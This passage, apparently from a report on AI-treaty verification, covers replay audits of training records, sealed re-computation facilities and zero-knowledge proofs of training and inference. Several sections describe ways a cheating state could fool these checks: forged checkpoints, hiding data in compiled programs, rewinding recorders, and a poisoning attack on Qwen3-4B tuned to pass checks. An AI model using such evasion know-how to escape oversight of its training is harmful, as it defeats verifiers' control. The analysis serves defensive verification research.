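The bigger problem is that nobody knows how long a war will last. *Time-lock encryption* notes that it is hard to see how mathematics could observe an event, and looks instead for a scheme that opens after a certain date. A rival that receives a 500-day puzzle can read the records before a 900-day war ends. If the state chooses ten years and the war ends after 500 days, inspectors who depend on the puzzle must wait more than eight more years. The state can't extend the delay by issuing a harder puzzle, because the rival still has the old one.

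A time lock works better as a delay that starts after the holders decide to release the key. Bellare and Goldwasser split the puzzle itself among several trustees, so nobody can begin solving it until enough of them combine their pieces. The trustees can check in advance both their pieces and how much computation the puzzle will require. Bellare and Goldwasser were thinking of government wiretapping, and worried that an untrustworthy government might replace a trustworthy one and immediately read everyone's messages.

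For wartime records, this would remove the need to predict when the war will end. The seven holders could wait until it was over, and four of them would then start a puzzle designed to take 60 days. If an invader captured four holders during the war and the state learned of it, the state would have up to 60 days to move the encrypted records or change any plans described in them. Giving each day's key its own puzzle would also mean that opening all 500 days at once took much more computing power. After the MIT result, the state should assume that its enemy can solve the puzzle several times faster than any computer the state knows about.

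## Checking training records by re-running samples

Inspectors can test whether a record is true by repeating the computation it describes, which researchers call replay, and checking whether they get almost the same weights. They can't repeat all the computation done during a war, so they re-run only a random sample.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose that, according to the state's log, a permitted model was training on day 212, and the state saved a checkpoint every hour.

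1. The inspectors copy the state's chain of published hashes, so that the state can no longer change its records. They then choose an hour at random. *OVIG*, for example, makes the choice by hashing the committed records together with a random number that becomes public only afterwards. The state can't predict the choice, and the inspectors can't steer it towards the secrets that interest them most.
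2. The state hands over the checkpoints from the start and end of that hour, along with the data, code and settings used between them.
3. A sealed facility hashes all of this and compares the hashes with the wartime commitments.
4. The facility loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps, and produces its own version of the second checkpoint.
5. It compares the two versions and reports whether the difference is within an agreed tolerance.

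*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats a missing file, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the state. If the replay gives a different result, the draft calls for an investigation, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. The first rule is too strict after a war, when shelling may have destroyed files. Inspectors could instead count the hours those files covered as unexplained time, which becomes serious as the total approaches the 14.5 days that the forbidden run needs.

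### The sealed facility

The state has to give the facility its weights and data without revealing them to the inspectors. The draft proposes at least three small computer clusters inside the state's data centre, with no outside network connection. The state trusts one cluster, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All the clusters receive the same files and repeat the same work. A result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, the result contains little more than the hashes of the records that passed.

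Within each cluster, a small, simple computer controls the fast AI chips that do the replay. It gives them the inputs but not the recorded result, so a sabotaged chip can't copy the expected answer and has to do the calculation.

The inspecting party's machines could still leak information through deliberate failures, since each failure can signal one bit. The draft suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults but warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The facility is only a design so far, but nuclear arms-control researchers have built a similar system, CIVET, which analysed radiation readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer.

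### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false, a randomly picked record is true with probability 1 − p, and k independent picks are all true with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula used earlier. To make that chance at least c, inspectors need ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p) picks, rounded up.

| Share of false records | What it means at the example site | Picks for a 95% chance | Picks for a 99% chance |
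|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | One run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 102 | 157 |
| 1% | About a third of that run | 299 | 459 |
| 0.29% | One run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,032 | 1,586 |
| 0.1% | 12 hours of the whole site's work | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting of 0.1%. The number of picks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, so 157 are enough for either 12,000 hourly segments or 240 million chip-hours.

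The formula covers only false records, not omitted ones or work at a site that keeps no log. Replay also can't check whether a chip recorded as idle really was, because there is no computation to repeat. If a state logged the forbidden run as idle time, replay wouldn't detect it, and inspectors would have to compare the idle records with power readings.

A successful replay shows that a calculation gives the recorded result, but not how long the original chips took. The state could log ten minutes of genuine work as an hour and use the other fifty minutes for the forbidden run. The draft therefore recommends comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in that time.

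#### The cost of each check

Re-running a single sample can take a lot of computation. Suppose that, according to the log, the whole example site spent the entire break training one permitted model with a trillion parameters. Re-running 157 hours of that training would take 3.14 million chip-hours. If each cluster in the sealed facility had 500 chips as fast as the originals, the audit would take about 262 days.

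With checkpoints a minute apart, re-running 157 segments would take just over four days. But the state would have to store about 10,000 petabytes of checkpoints, on disks costing roughly €180 million.

The draft suggests that a facility could be as small as three server racks. That may be enough for checking answers to customers, which inspectors can re-run one at a time, but it is too small for re-running samples of this model's training. A rack of 32 H100s has less than 2.6 terabytes of fast memory, so three racks have less than 7.8 terabytes, and the model's full training state takes up 14 terabytes.

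Choi and colleagues suggest a way to store fewer checkpoints. The state re-runs a chosen hour of training on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, and the inspectors pick from those. They can repeat this until the remaining segment is short enough for them to check. The state could concentrate the whole discrepancy in one short segment and hope that the inspectors pick another, so the inspectors should first look for places where the weights moved unusually far. The method also requires that the state's cluster survived the war.

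### From Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Data

Replay audits date to Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme for settling disputes about who owns a model. The owner keeps checkpoints from training, and a verifier re-runs some of the training between them. Researchers later found ways to forge transcripts that passed the scheme's tests. It was also meant to stop only cheaters who use less computation than the original training took, and a state with 20,000 chips and 500 days may be willing to use more.

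Choi and colleagues' scheme, Proof-of-Training-Data, aims to stop any cheat whose attack is computationally feasible. They present it as a set of practical tests and do not claim to prove that it is secure. The most direct test is replay. Let W₀ and W₁ be the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and let W′ be the result of re-running it. The verifier calculates

‖W′ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

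where ‖ ‖ means the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The result is how far the replay missed the recorded checkpoint, relative to how far the segment moved the weights. An honest segment should give a value close to zero.

The seed derived from the hashed dataset protects against a different kind of forgery, in which a cheat chooses starting weights close to the finished model or arranges the data so that training moves towards it.

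#### The memorization test

Choi and colleagues also found a less compute-intensive test for segments that the verifier doesn't have the resources to re-run. During training, a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than similar unseen examples. For each example, the verifier takes the model's average error on unseen data and subtracts its error on that example. This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. If the state invented the checkpoint, the jump will usually be missing.

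The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of three models from the Pythia family, the largest of which had a billion parameters. They simulated several kinds of cheating:

- When they joined two separate training runs, the weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
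- When they filled the gap with averages of the checkpoints on either side, the weights moved smoothly but the memorization test failed.
- When they skipped some of the declared data, the test detected even small omissions.
- When they added undeclared data, the memorization test noticed nothing, because the verifier didn't know which examples to test. Replay did detect the change, even when the additions amounted to only 5% of a segment.

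Under an AI treaty, a state hiding forbidden training is most likely to add data, which is the change the low-compute test is worst at detecting. Choi and colleagues say a cheat might also disguise large changes in the weights by declaring a higher learning rate than it used. However, the memorization effect got stronger in larger models, though it weakened towards the end of training.

They estimate that their new tests would use 1.3% of the original training computation if the verifier sampled 1% of the data. For a permitted run that used the whole example site for 500 days, that is 130,000 chip-days, or 260 days on a cluster of 500 chips. After a long war, inspectors might have to run even the tests that need little computation on only a sample of the records.

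### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but they split sums of millions of numbers among many small processors, and the split varies with the chip, software version and batch size. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences accumulate. Verifiers therefore compare short segments rather than repeating a whole run and expecting an identical model.

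Inspectors therefore need a tolerance wide enough for honest states to pass but narrow enough that a cheat cannot hide real changes within it.

#### Measuring the tolerance

*OVIG* sets its tolerance by experiment. Before the training under audit, someone trustworthy runs a short stretch of honest training and repeats it on different chips. The paper's tests used nine types of Nvidia chip and one from AMD. *OVIG* compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter, because differences can shrink by the time they reach the weights. It records the sizes of the honest differences across the parameters, from smallest to largest, and multiplies them by three to get the limits.

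They tested four kinds of cheating on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator:

- leaving out a tenth of each batch
- reusing an old gradient
- calculating with less precision than declared
- slightly altering the data

*OVIG* detected every case of cheating. The average difference ranged from about 700 to two million times the tolerance, depending on the model and the kind of cheating.

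The developers then tried to exploit the tolerance. They pushed Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, towards chosen wrong answers while trying to pass the checks. Without checks, the attack succeeded for 86% of the targets. With *OVIG*, it never succeeded, even when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. A check based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, also stopped the attack when the verifier examined every step, but the check failed every time when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. Spacing checkpoints far apart to save storage is therefore safe only if the comparison remains strict.

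The attack also succeeded for 86% of the targets under Proof-of-Training-Data, but this result is weak evidence about the full scheme because the developers tested only the memorization part and left out replay.

*OVIG* also requires little storage and additional computation. For a hypothetical run of a million steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. A committee of five verifiers checking 5% of the run added 14.3% to the total computation. But these figures come from fine-tuning a single part of Qwen3-4B with about 25 million parameters. The same tolerance may not work for training a trillion-parameter model from scratch on thousands of chips.

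#### False alarms

When the developers applied a tolerance measured in one setting to another, it rejected an average of 0.055% of honest segments and at worst 1.1%. At the average rate, an innocent state facing 157 checks would have an 8% chance of failing at least one. At the worst rate, the chance would be 82%, and inspectors would expect one or two failures. If 2.9% of the records were false and replay detected all of them, inspectors would expect four or five failures.

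A single failure is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Inspectors can re-run the failed segment on different chips, then draw more samples to see whether the failures continue. They will also need more samples if the tolerance lets some false records through. If half of the false records pass, inspectors need 316 samples instead of 157 for a 99% chance of detecting the forbidden run.

One commenter on Cankaya's draft warns that a cheat could exploit this uncertainty by keeping its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, until inspectors get used to dismissing them. Agreeing before the break on the expected false-alarm rate would make this harder.

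#### Removing the differences

Inspectors would need no tolerance if replay gave exactly the same digits every time, which the draft reports is possible for models answering customers. Cankaya found that results varied unpredictably only when several processors updated the same number in whatever order they finished. Software can avoid this, and in 2026 he reproduced the output of Qwen3-4B exactly by imitating the order in which the original chips added numbers. The draft also describes Verde, which gets identical results from different Nvidia chips by controlling the order of operations and using 32-bit precision. In the discussion below the draft, Cankaya says that V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, answers requests fully deterministically.

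Whether re-running samples works for training is less settled. The commenter who raised the problem of false alarms accepted Cankaya's evidence about answering customers but argued that training is harder because each step depends on the one before. An exact replay also requires every part of the software to behave predictably, including code that chipmakers keep secret. Cankaya recommends verifying answers to customers first and inspecting finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

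Exact replay can also require much more computation and storage. *OVIG* compares its system with one that records rounding decisions during training so that a verifier can reproduce them, and calculates that the latter would need 4.75 times as much additional computation and about 1,150 times as much storage. For training records, allowing a measured tolerance currently looks more practical than exact replay. Cryptographic proofs might eventually make replay unnecessary, but they add overhead of their own.

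### Replaying steps while the war continues

Liu and Sharma avoid waiting for the inspectors by re-running some of the training steps as they happen. Their system, Training Witnesses, works as follows:

1. Before each step, a recording program takes a short fingerprint of the weights, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state.
2. The chips carry out the step, and the program fingerprints the results.
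3. The program hashes these records with a secret that changes every time, and uses the result to decide whether to check the step. It selects about 1% of steps.
4. If it selects the step, the same chips repeat it from the saved inputs, and the program compares the results.
5. The program signs the outcome and adds it to a chain that inspectors can examine later.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For the largest, which they trained on two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected data tampering large enough to influence a model, including the additions that the memorization test misses. When they tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, they found no meaningful change that escaped detection.

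The same formula applies, with k now the number of false steps, each of which has a 1% chance of being selected. A single false step has a 99% chance of not being selected. With 459 false steps, the chance that none is selected is below 1%. A forbidden training run would take many more steps than that, but inserting a small backdoor might not.

The great advantage for a state at war is that the original chips and software are still in place when the check is run. But the overhead also comes during the war. If it stayed at 19% on a large site, 500 days of training would take 595, and an army that needed the computing power might switch the system off.

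#### What the inspectors have to trust

The main assumption, as before, is that nobody can tamper with the obscured program that signs the chain. Liu and Sharma suggest replacing that program with a cryptographic proof when stronger security is needed. They call their protection against changes to the surrounding Python software "best-effort" and also assume that the verifier can see the model's starting state.

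The checks also assume that the verifier can count attempts at a training run. The recording program generates a random single-use number for each run, and the verifier registers only one attempt per number. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so a cheat can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss its false steps. This assumption is particularly hard to satisfy during the break in contact, when nobody from the inspecting party can count the attempts.

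The state might not have to restart the whole run. If it could save and restore the recording program's memory, it could go back one step whenever a false step was selected for checking, make a small change, and try again. The program discards each secret after use to prevent these repeated attempts, but restoring the memory would bring the old secret back. A sealed recorder supplied by the inspecting party would be harder to rewind than a program on the state's own computers. Promptly publishing the chain outside the state would also leave less time for these attempts.

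Because of these weaknesses, the state should keep its checkpoints and data even if it uses Training Witnesses. The inspectors could then repeat some of the wartime checks themselves.

### When the original machines are gone

A replay after a long war may have to run on very different equipment. The state may have sold its chips, scrapped them or lost them to bombing. New chips may not run the old software, and the company that made the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) may no longer support it. *OVIG* acknowledges that its tolerance may stop being valid after substantial changes to the hardware or numerical software.

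The first of three ways to deal with missing hardware is to keep some of the original chips in sealed storage, with spare parts. A working set of 500 would be 2.5% of the example site's stock, but a state losing chips in the fighting might be tempted to use the stored ones.

The second is emulation, in which software on a newer machine imitates the old chips' arithmetic. According to the draft, inspectors don't need identical hardware if they know the order in which the original chips added numbers. But Cankaya describes his emulator as a proof of concept, not optimized for speed, and he demonstrated it on a model answering requests. Emulating a training step spread over 20,000 chips would be a much larger task.

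The third is to measure the tolerance again on the new chips. This requires training records that both sides know to be honest. Before the break, they could do a short reference run together, with inspectors present, and each keep a hash of the results. After the war, the difference between the old results and a new replay would show how much the change of equipment matters. The reference run should resemble the state's real training, since a tolerance measured on a small model may not apply to a large one.

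#### What to keep with the records

Some of the information needed for a replay is easy to forget because nobody has to record it while the original system is running.

| What the state should archive | Why inspectors need it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints with the optimizer's full state | The next training step depends on both |
| The processed data in its exact order, including any data the model generated during training | Cleaning the raw text again with newer software may give different data |
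| Random seeds and the positions of the random-number generators | Training uses random numbers throughout, not only at the start |
| Source code and the compiled program for a training step | The source explains the calculation, and the compiled program fixes how the chips carried it out |
| Complete copies of the libraries, compilers, drivers and firmware | A version number is useless if nobody can obtain that version |
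| The chip models, batch sizes and division of work among chips | All of these can affect rounding |
| The reference run and the agreed tolerance | Inspectors need them to distinguish changes in equipment from cheating |
| Original chips with spare parts, or a tested emulator | The archived software needs something to run on |
| A diary of crashes, restarts and manual changes | A single skipped batch can make an honest replay fail |

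The compiled program needs careful checking because a cheat could hide undeclared training data inside it. Liu and Sharma use standard tools to export each training step as a self-contained program, then hash it and measure its size. An unusually large file would be a warning sign.

The diary matters because staff may not be available to explain what happened. Suppose a power cut on day 195 interrupted a run, and an engineer restarted it by hand and skipped a damaged file. By the time of the audit, the engineer may have died or left the country. Without a note written at the time, inspectors can't tell this honest mistake from a false record.

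The state also has to commit to all of these items during the war. Otherwise it could try different compilers and settings afterwards until some combination made a false record pass. The state can store one copy of the software for thousands of training steps and include that copy's hash in each daily log.

Both sides should test the archive before hostilities begin. People who did not work on the original training should choose a few old segments and try to re-run them using only the archived material. During the war, the state's own staff could repeat the test every few months and, while the original equipment is still available for comparison, replace anything that has stopped working.

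Delay can also help the inspectors. Faster chips would let them check more segments in the same time, as long as the new chips could run the old calculations. According to the draft, inspectors can also return to stored records with better analysis software, so a state that falsifies its records has to fool methods that didn't exist when it wrote them. The state therefore shouldn't delete its archive after passing the first audit.

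## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

A sealed replay facility works only if the state loads its weights and data onto machines that its former enemy helped to supply. With a zero-knowledge proof, the state would instead run the check on its own computers and give the inspectors a file that lets them verify the result without seeing the weights or data.

For a training run, the state would prove, for example, that starting from the weights behind commitment A and running the code behind commitment B on the data behind commitment C gives the final weights behind commitment D. The inspectors know only the four commitments, while the state also knows the weights, code and data behind them, which cryptographers call the witness. For inference, meaning the use of a finished model, the state would prove that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular request.

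Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, require such a proof system to have these properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest state can produce a proof that the inspectors' software accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating state has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the software accepts.
- Zero knowledge: the inspectors learn that the statement is true and nothing else about the witness.

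Completeness in this sense does not mean that a state has declared everything it had to. A state could give valid proofs for nine training runs without declaring a tenth.

### Turning one training step into a proof

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, where every result is the remainder after division by a prime number p. The state translates each operation in a training step into a constraint, which is an equation in this arithmetic.

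Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 5, and should turn the input x = 3 into the target y = 3. One training step with a learning rate of 1/8 gives these constraints:

| Operation | Constraint | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | a = w × x | 15 = 5 × 3 |
| Error | e = a − y | 12 = 15 − 3 |
| Gradient | g = e × x | 36 = 12 × 3 |
| Division by 8, rounded down | g = 8q + r | 36 = 8 × 4 + 4 |
| New weight | w′ = w − q | 1 = 5 − 4 |

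The state could exploit rounding to cheat. If p is 97, it could claim that q = 53 and r = 0, because 8 × 53 = 424, which leaves a remainder of 36 after division by 97. The new weight would then be −48 instead of 1. The proof system prevents this by also requiring r to be between 0 and 7 and q between 0 and 11, so that 8q + r can never reach 97. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and sets such bounds throughout. When Solberg removed one bound as a test, a forged proof passed.

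Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the state shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the output for each.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large matrices, and writing a constraint for every multiplication would take far too much computation. Freivalds' algorithm can check a matrix product C = AB without repeating it. The verifier picks a random vector v and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion, and a wrong C almost always fails. Many proof systems use a related technique called sumcheck.

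The state then produces the proof:

1. It lists every value in the calculation, including the intermediate ones, and commits to the list.
2. It hashes the commitment to get random test points, which it could not have predicted.
3. It treats the listed values as points on polynomials, evaluates the constraints at the test points, and opens the parts of the commitment that the inspectors need to check the results.

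A false value changes the polynomials at almost every point. A polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d points, unless it is zero everywhere. Solberg's system draws its main test points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the inspectors' software can catch a false value by checking very few points.

#### Whole numbers and floating point

AI chips usually train models with floating-point numbers, rounding the result of every operation. Rounding breaks Freivalds' algorithm, because A(Bv) and Cv add the same numbers in different orders. Most proof systems therefore work on a whole-number version of the model. A state could answer customers' requests with that version, at some loss of quality. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

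A whole-number proof doesn't help with a training run that the state has already carried out in floating point, since it would describe a different calculation with different final weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes proving the floating-point operations themselves. Its constraints would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and enforce the official rounding rules, using about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

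#### Folding many steps into one proof

Each step's proof includes the hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the end of one step has to match the start of the next. The state can use recursion so that inspectors don't have to check thousands of files. The proof for step 2 also establishes that the checking software accepted the proof for step 1, and so on, until a single proof covers the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that proof to be about 200 kilobytes.

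The chain of proofs can also carry a running total of the computation:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + computation in step t, with F(t) ≤ 10²⁵ FLOP

A state could then prove that a run stayed within the treaty's limit without revealing the model's design. However, recursion for large models is unfinished. Solberg has built only the part that checks hashes.

### What existing systems can prove

Early proofs of training covered small networks. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Liu and Sharma report that zkDL, another early system, took less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA (2026) comes closest to proving the training of a large language model, but it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set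 of extra ones.

Proofs of inference have advanced further. In 2024, zkLLM proved inference for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller model, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system, DeepProve, on the GPT-2 family. FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, handled the largest model in the table. Solberg summarises its results. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a separate system by an independent researcher.

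A dash means that the source gives no figure. A mebibyte (MiB) is about 1.05 megabytes.

| System | What it proved | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11 | about 15 minutes | — | — | — |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | under 1 second | — | — | — |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | about 250 seconds | — | — | Nvidia A100 |
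| zkLLM | Inference, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | — | — | Nvidia A100 |
| zkLLM, measured again | One inference | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds | — |
| DeepProve | Inference, 16 tokens | GPT-2 Large, about 0.8 billion | 526 seconds | — | — | 32 processor threads |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations of inference, 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | — | under 0.5 seconds | — |
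| FlashProve | Inference, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 223 seconds | 18.8 megabytes per request | — | Nvidia H100 |
| Sable | Inference, 4,096 tokens | 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve-Next | Inference | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | 0.01 seconds | Graphics chip |

The systems differ in what they prove. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but by default confirms only one output token per text. Song has not yet shown that the version in the table is fully zero-knowledge.

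### The cost of proving a frontier run

Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run, so the compute required has to be extrapolated from smaller results. FlashProve is a good starting point because it hides the weights and was tested on an H100, the chip in the worked example. By Solberg's calculation, it took 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, counting only the parameters each token uses.

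Suppose the example state wants to prove a permitted run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, takes two, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes four.

1. The run involves 10²⁵ ÷ 6, or about 1.67×10²⁴, combinations of a parameter and a token.
2. At 0.56 picoseconds each, proving the forward passes takes 9.3×10¹¹ chip-seconds.
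3. Adding the backward passes triples this to 2.8×10¹² chip-seconds.
4. Divided among 20,000 chips, the proof takes 1.4×10⁸ seconds, or about 4.4 years.

The training would take 14.5 days, so the proof would take about 112 times as long. The estimate assumes that proving time is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, that the backward pass takes twice as long to prove as the forward pass, and that the state trained the model in integer arithmetic. It leaves out the optimizer.

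Assuming that proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens gives only a rough estimate. In the DeepProve tests, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* found that eight times as many tokens took only about 1.8 times as long to prove. Solberg found the opposite with long texts, where one text of 16,384 tokens took 57% longer than four texts of 4,096 tokens each.

If the state trained in floating point, a full proof is infeasible. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP contains about 5×10²⁴ multiply-adds, each of which needs 90 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a chip can prove a million constraints per second. At that rate, the 20,000 chips would need roughly 700 million years.

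The design therefore proves only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of most large matrix products. For one product in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this would cut proving time on 1,024 chips from about 14 hours to seven seconds. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% were wrong, it would be 63%. Sampling is probably good enough to catch a large amount of hidden training, but less reliable for catching a small, deliberate change to a model.

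Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept could take about 36 months. They have not measured either figure. They report that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in ordinary floating point, and they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof is impossible. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that, like FlashProve's test model, use only some of their parameters for each token.

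### Proving after the war

If a state commits to its code, data, starting weights and checkpoints during the war, it can't change them afterwards. It can therefore leave the proofs, which take years of computing time, until the inspectors return.

Waiting could greatly reduce the computing time these proofs need. Solberg gives zkLLM's 2024 rate as 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token. At that rate, the proof in the example would have occupied 20,000 chips for about 240 years. FlashProve's rate two years later is 54 times lower, partly because it uses a newer chip. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

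The inspectors can also ask for proofs of only a few steps, chosen at random. If they pick 157 steps, as in the replay audit, and each step lasted ten seconds, proving them at 112 times the original computation would occupy the whole site for about two days. For each proof, the state could load the last hourly checkpoint before the chosen step, privately re-run the training up to that step, and prove that step alone. The re-runs would add about three days, but the state wouldn't have to store the weights from every step. This works only if the state hashed the results of every step during the war, since otherwise it could prove a step that it had invented afterwards.

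*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the same idea within a single inference by proving only some of a model's layers. Its tests ranged from GPT-2 to a model with 70 billion parameters, though the largest test was a single run. In most tests, the committed records alone determined which layers were proved. A state with a year to spare could keep changing a harmless detail and committing again until the selection missed its false layers, so the selection should also depend on a random number drawn after the commitment, as in a replay audit.

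#### What the state can't postpone

To produce these proofs, the state has to train its models so that repeating a run gives exactly the same numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. One common way of dividing a larger model among chips is much harder to make repeatable, and the available settings reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. An army short of computing power might refuse to accept that loss of speed.

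The choice of hash function also affects how much work later proofs take. Proving one hash takes about 7,500 constraints with SHA-256 but about 75 with Poseidon, a function designed for proof systems. The two sides should agree on a hash function before the break. A newer function greatly reduces that work but gives the state one more thing to trust, which is why Solberg kept a conventional one.

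Even an honest state may be unable to prove a step, because chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean 70 to 700 errors in the example run. A step that contains one would not satisfy the constraints. The state could repeat suspicious steps while the run is still under way, or log any errors it notices. Otherwise the inspectors would have to decide afterwards whether a few unprovable steps were accidents.

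#### Testing a model instead of its training

Inspectors may sometimes care more about what a model can do than how a state trained it. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the state commits to the weights before the inspectors choose their test questions, then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The inspectors might test the model's skill in a particular field or whether it refuses dangerous requests. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

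This suits a delayed check because the state could commit to its models during the war and the inspectors could write the questions years later. But the timings cover only the model's main operations, and the score does not show how much computation the training took. The state could also have left a more capable model out of the commitments.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only what the state committed to. It gives no information about undeclared runs on other chips or about training after the last committed step. A state could prove that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, then secretly continue training from the final checkpoint, and the running total would still be correct for the steps it covered.

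The proof also can't show that the state described its data honestly. It shows that training used certain files, but not that files labeled "weather records" contain weather records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data, inside the proof, to show that the share of forbidden material is below a limit. A state that has the classifier could keep rewriting its data until it passes.

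False records at the point of capture are just as serious. A proof that a calculation is correct doesn't show where or when it took place, so doing the declared work in a hidden data centre would get past a proof too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on network taps to connect the committed values to traffic in the data centre. They also have the auditor choose the data for the first training step, to show that the committed procedure actually runs. With no auditor present, a random beacon could choose the data, but someone would still have to guard the taps.

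A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography used in *Seal, Then Sample* and zkLLM, which would let its owner forge proofs. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, which quantum computers should weaken far less. Delaying a proof helps because inspectors can require a method that is still secure when the state produces it. An old proof based on elliptic curves would keep its value only if a reliable timestamp showed that it existed before large quantum computers did.

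The method in *Seal, Then Sample* also needs starting parameters derived from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. The tests used parameters generated locally. Two rival states would have to generate the parameters together without either side learning the number.

### Proofs compared with replay

| | Sealed replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per sampled step | About three times the original, with three clusters | About 112 times the original, by the estimate above |
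| Secrecy | Weights and data enter the facility, and only the result leaves | Weights and data stay on the state's own machines |
| What the inspecting party trusts | Its own cluster and the guarding of the facility | The cryptography and its own checking software |
| What the state trusts | That the facility leaks nothing | That the proof reveals nothing |
| Rounding differences | Acceptable within an agreed tolerance | Not acceptable |

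With present technology, replay is a better choice than zero-knowledge proofs because it takes much less computation and can handle training that isn't exactly repeatable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also makes sealed re-computation its main plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

However, proofs have a strong political advantage after a war. The inspecting party needs no machines inside the state's data centre, and the state can inspect every byte of the proof before handing it over. Any number of governments could check the same file, whereas each government that distrusted a replay would want its own cluster in the facility. The inspecting party still depends on the proof's constraints being right, since a single missing bound can let a forgery through, but the constraints contain no secrets, so both sides can examine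 them before the war.

Methods that reveal a little information can be much faster. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals the values and weights along one path through the model. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, and the state needs only milliseconds to commit to a whole inference. Because each check discloses some of the weights, a state would probably accept this only for models it has already made public.

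The two sides could use replay for most samples and reserve proofs for models the state refuses to put into a shared facility. They don't have to decide before the break, because both methods start from the same committed code, data and checkpoints. To keep proofs possible, the state has to make its training exactly repeatable and hash the results of every step during the war.

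## How nuclear inspectors reconstruct past production

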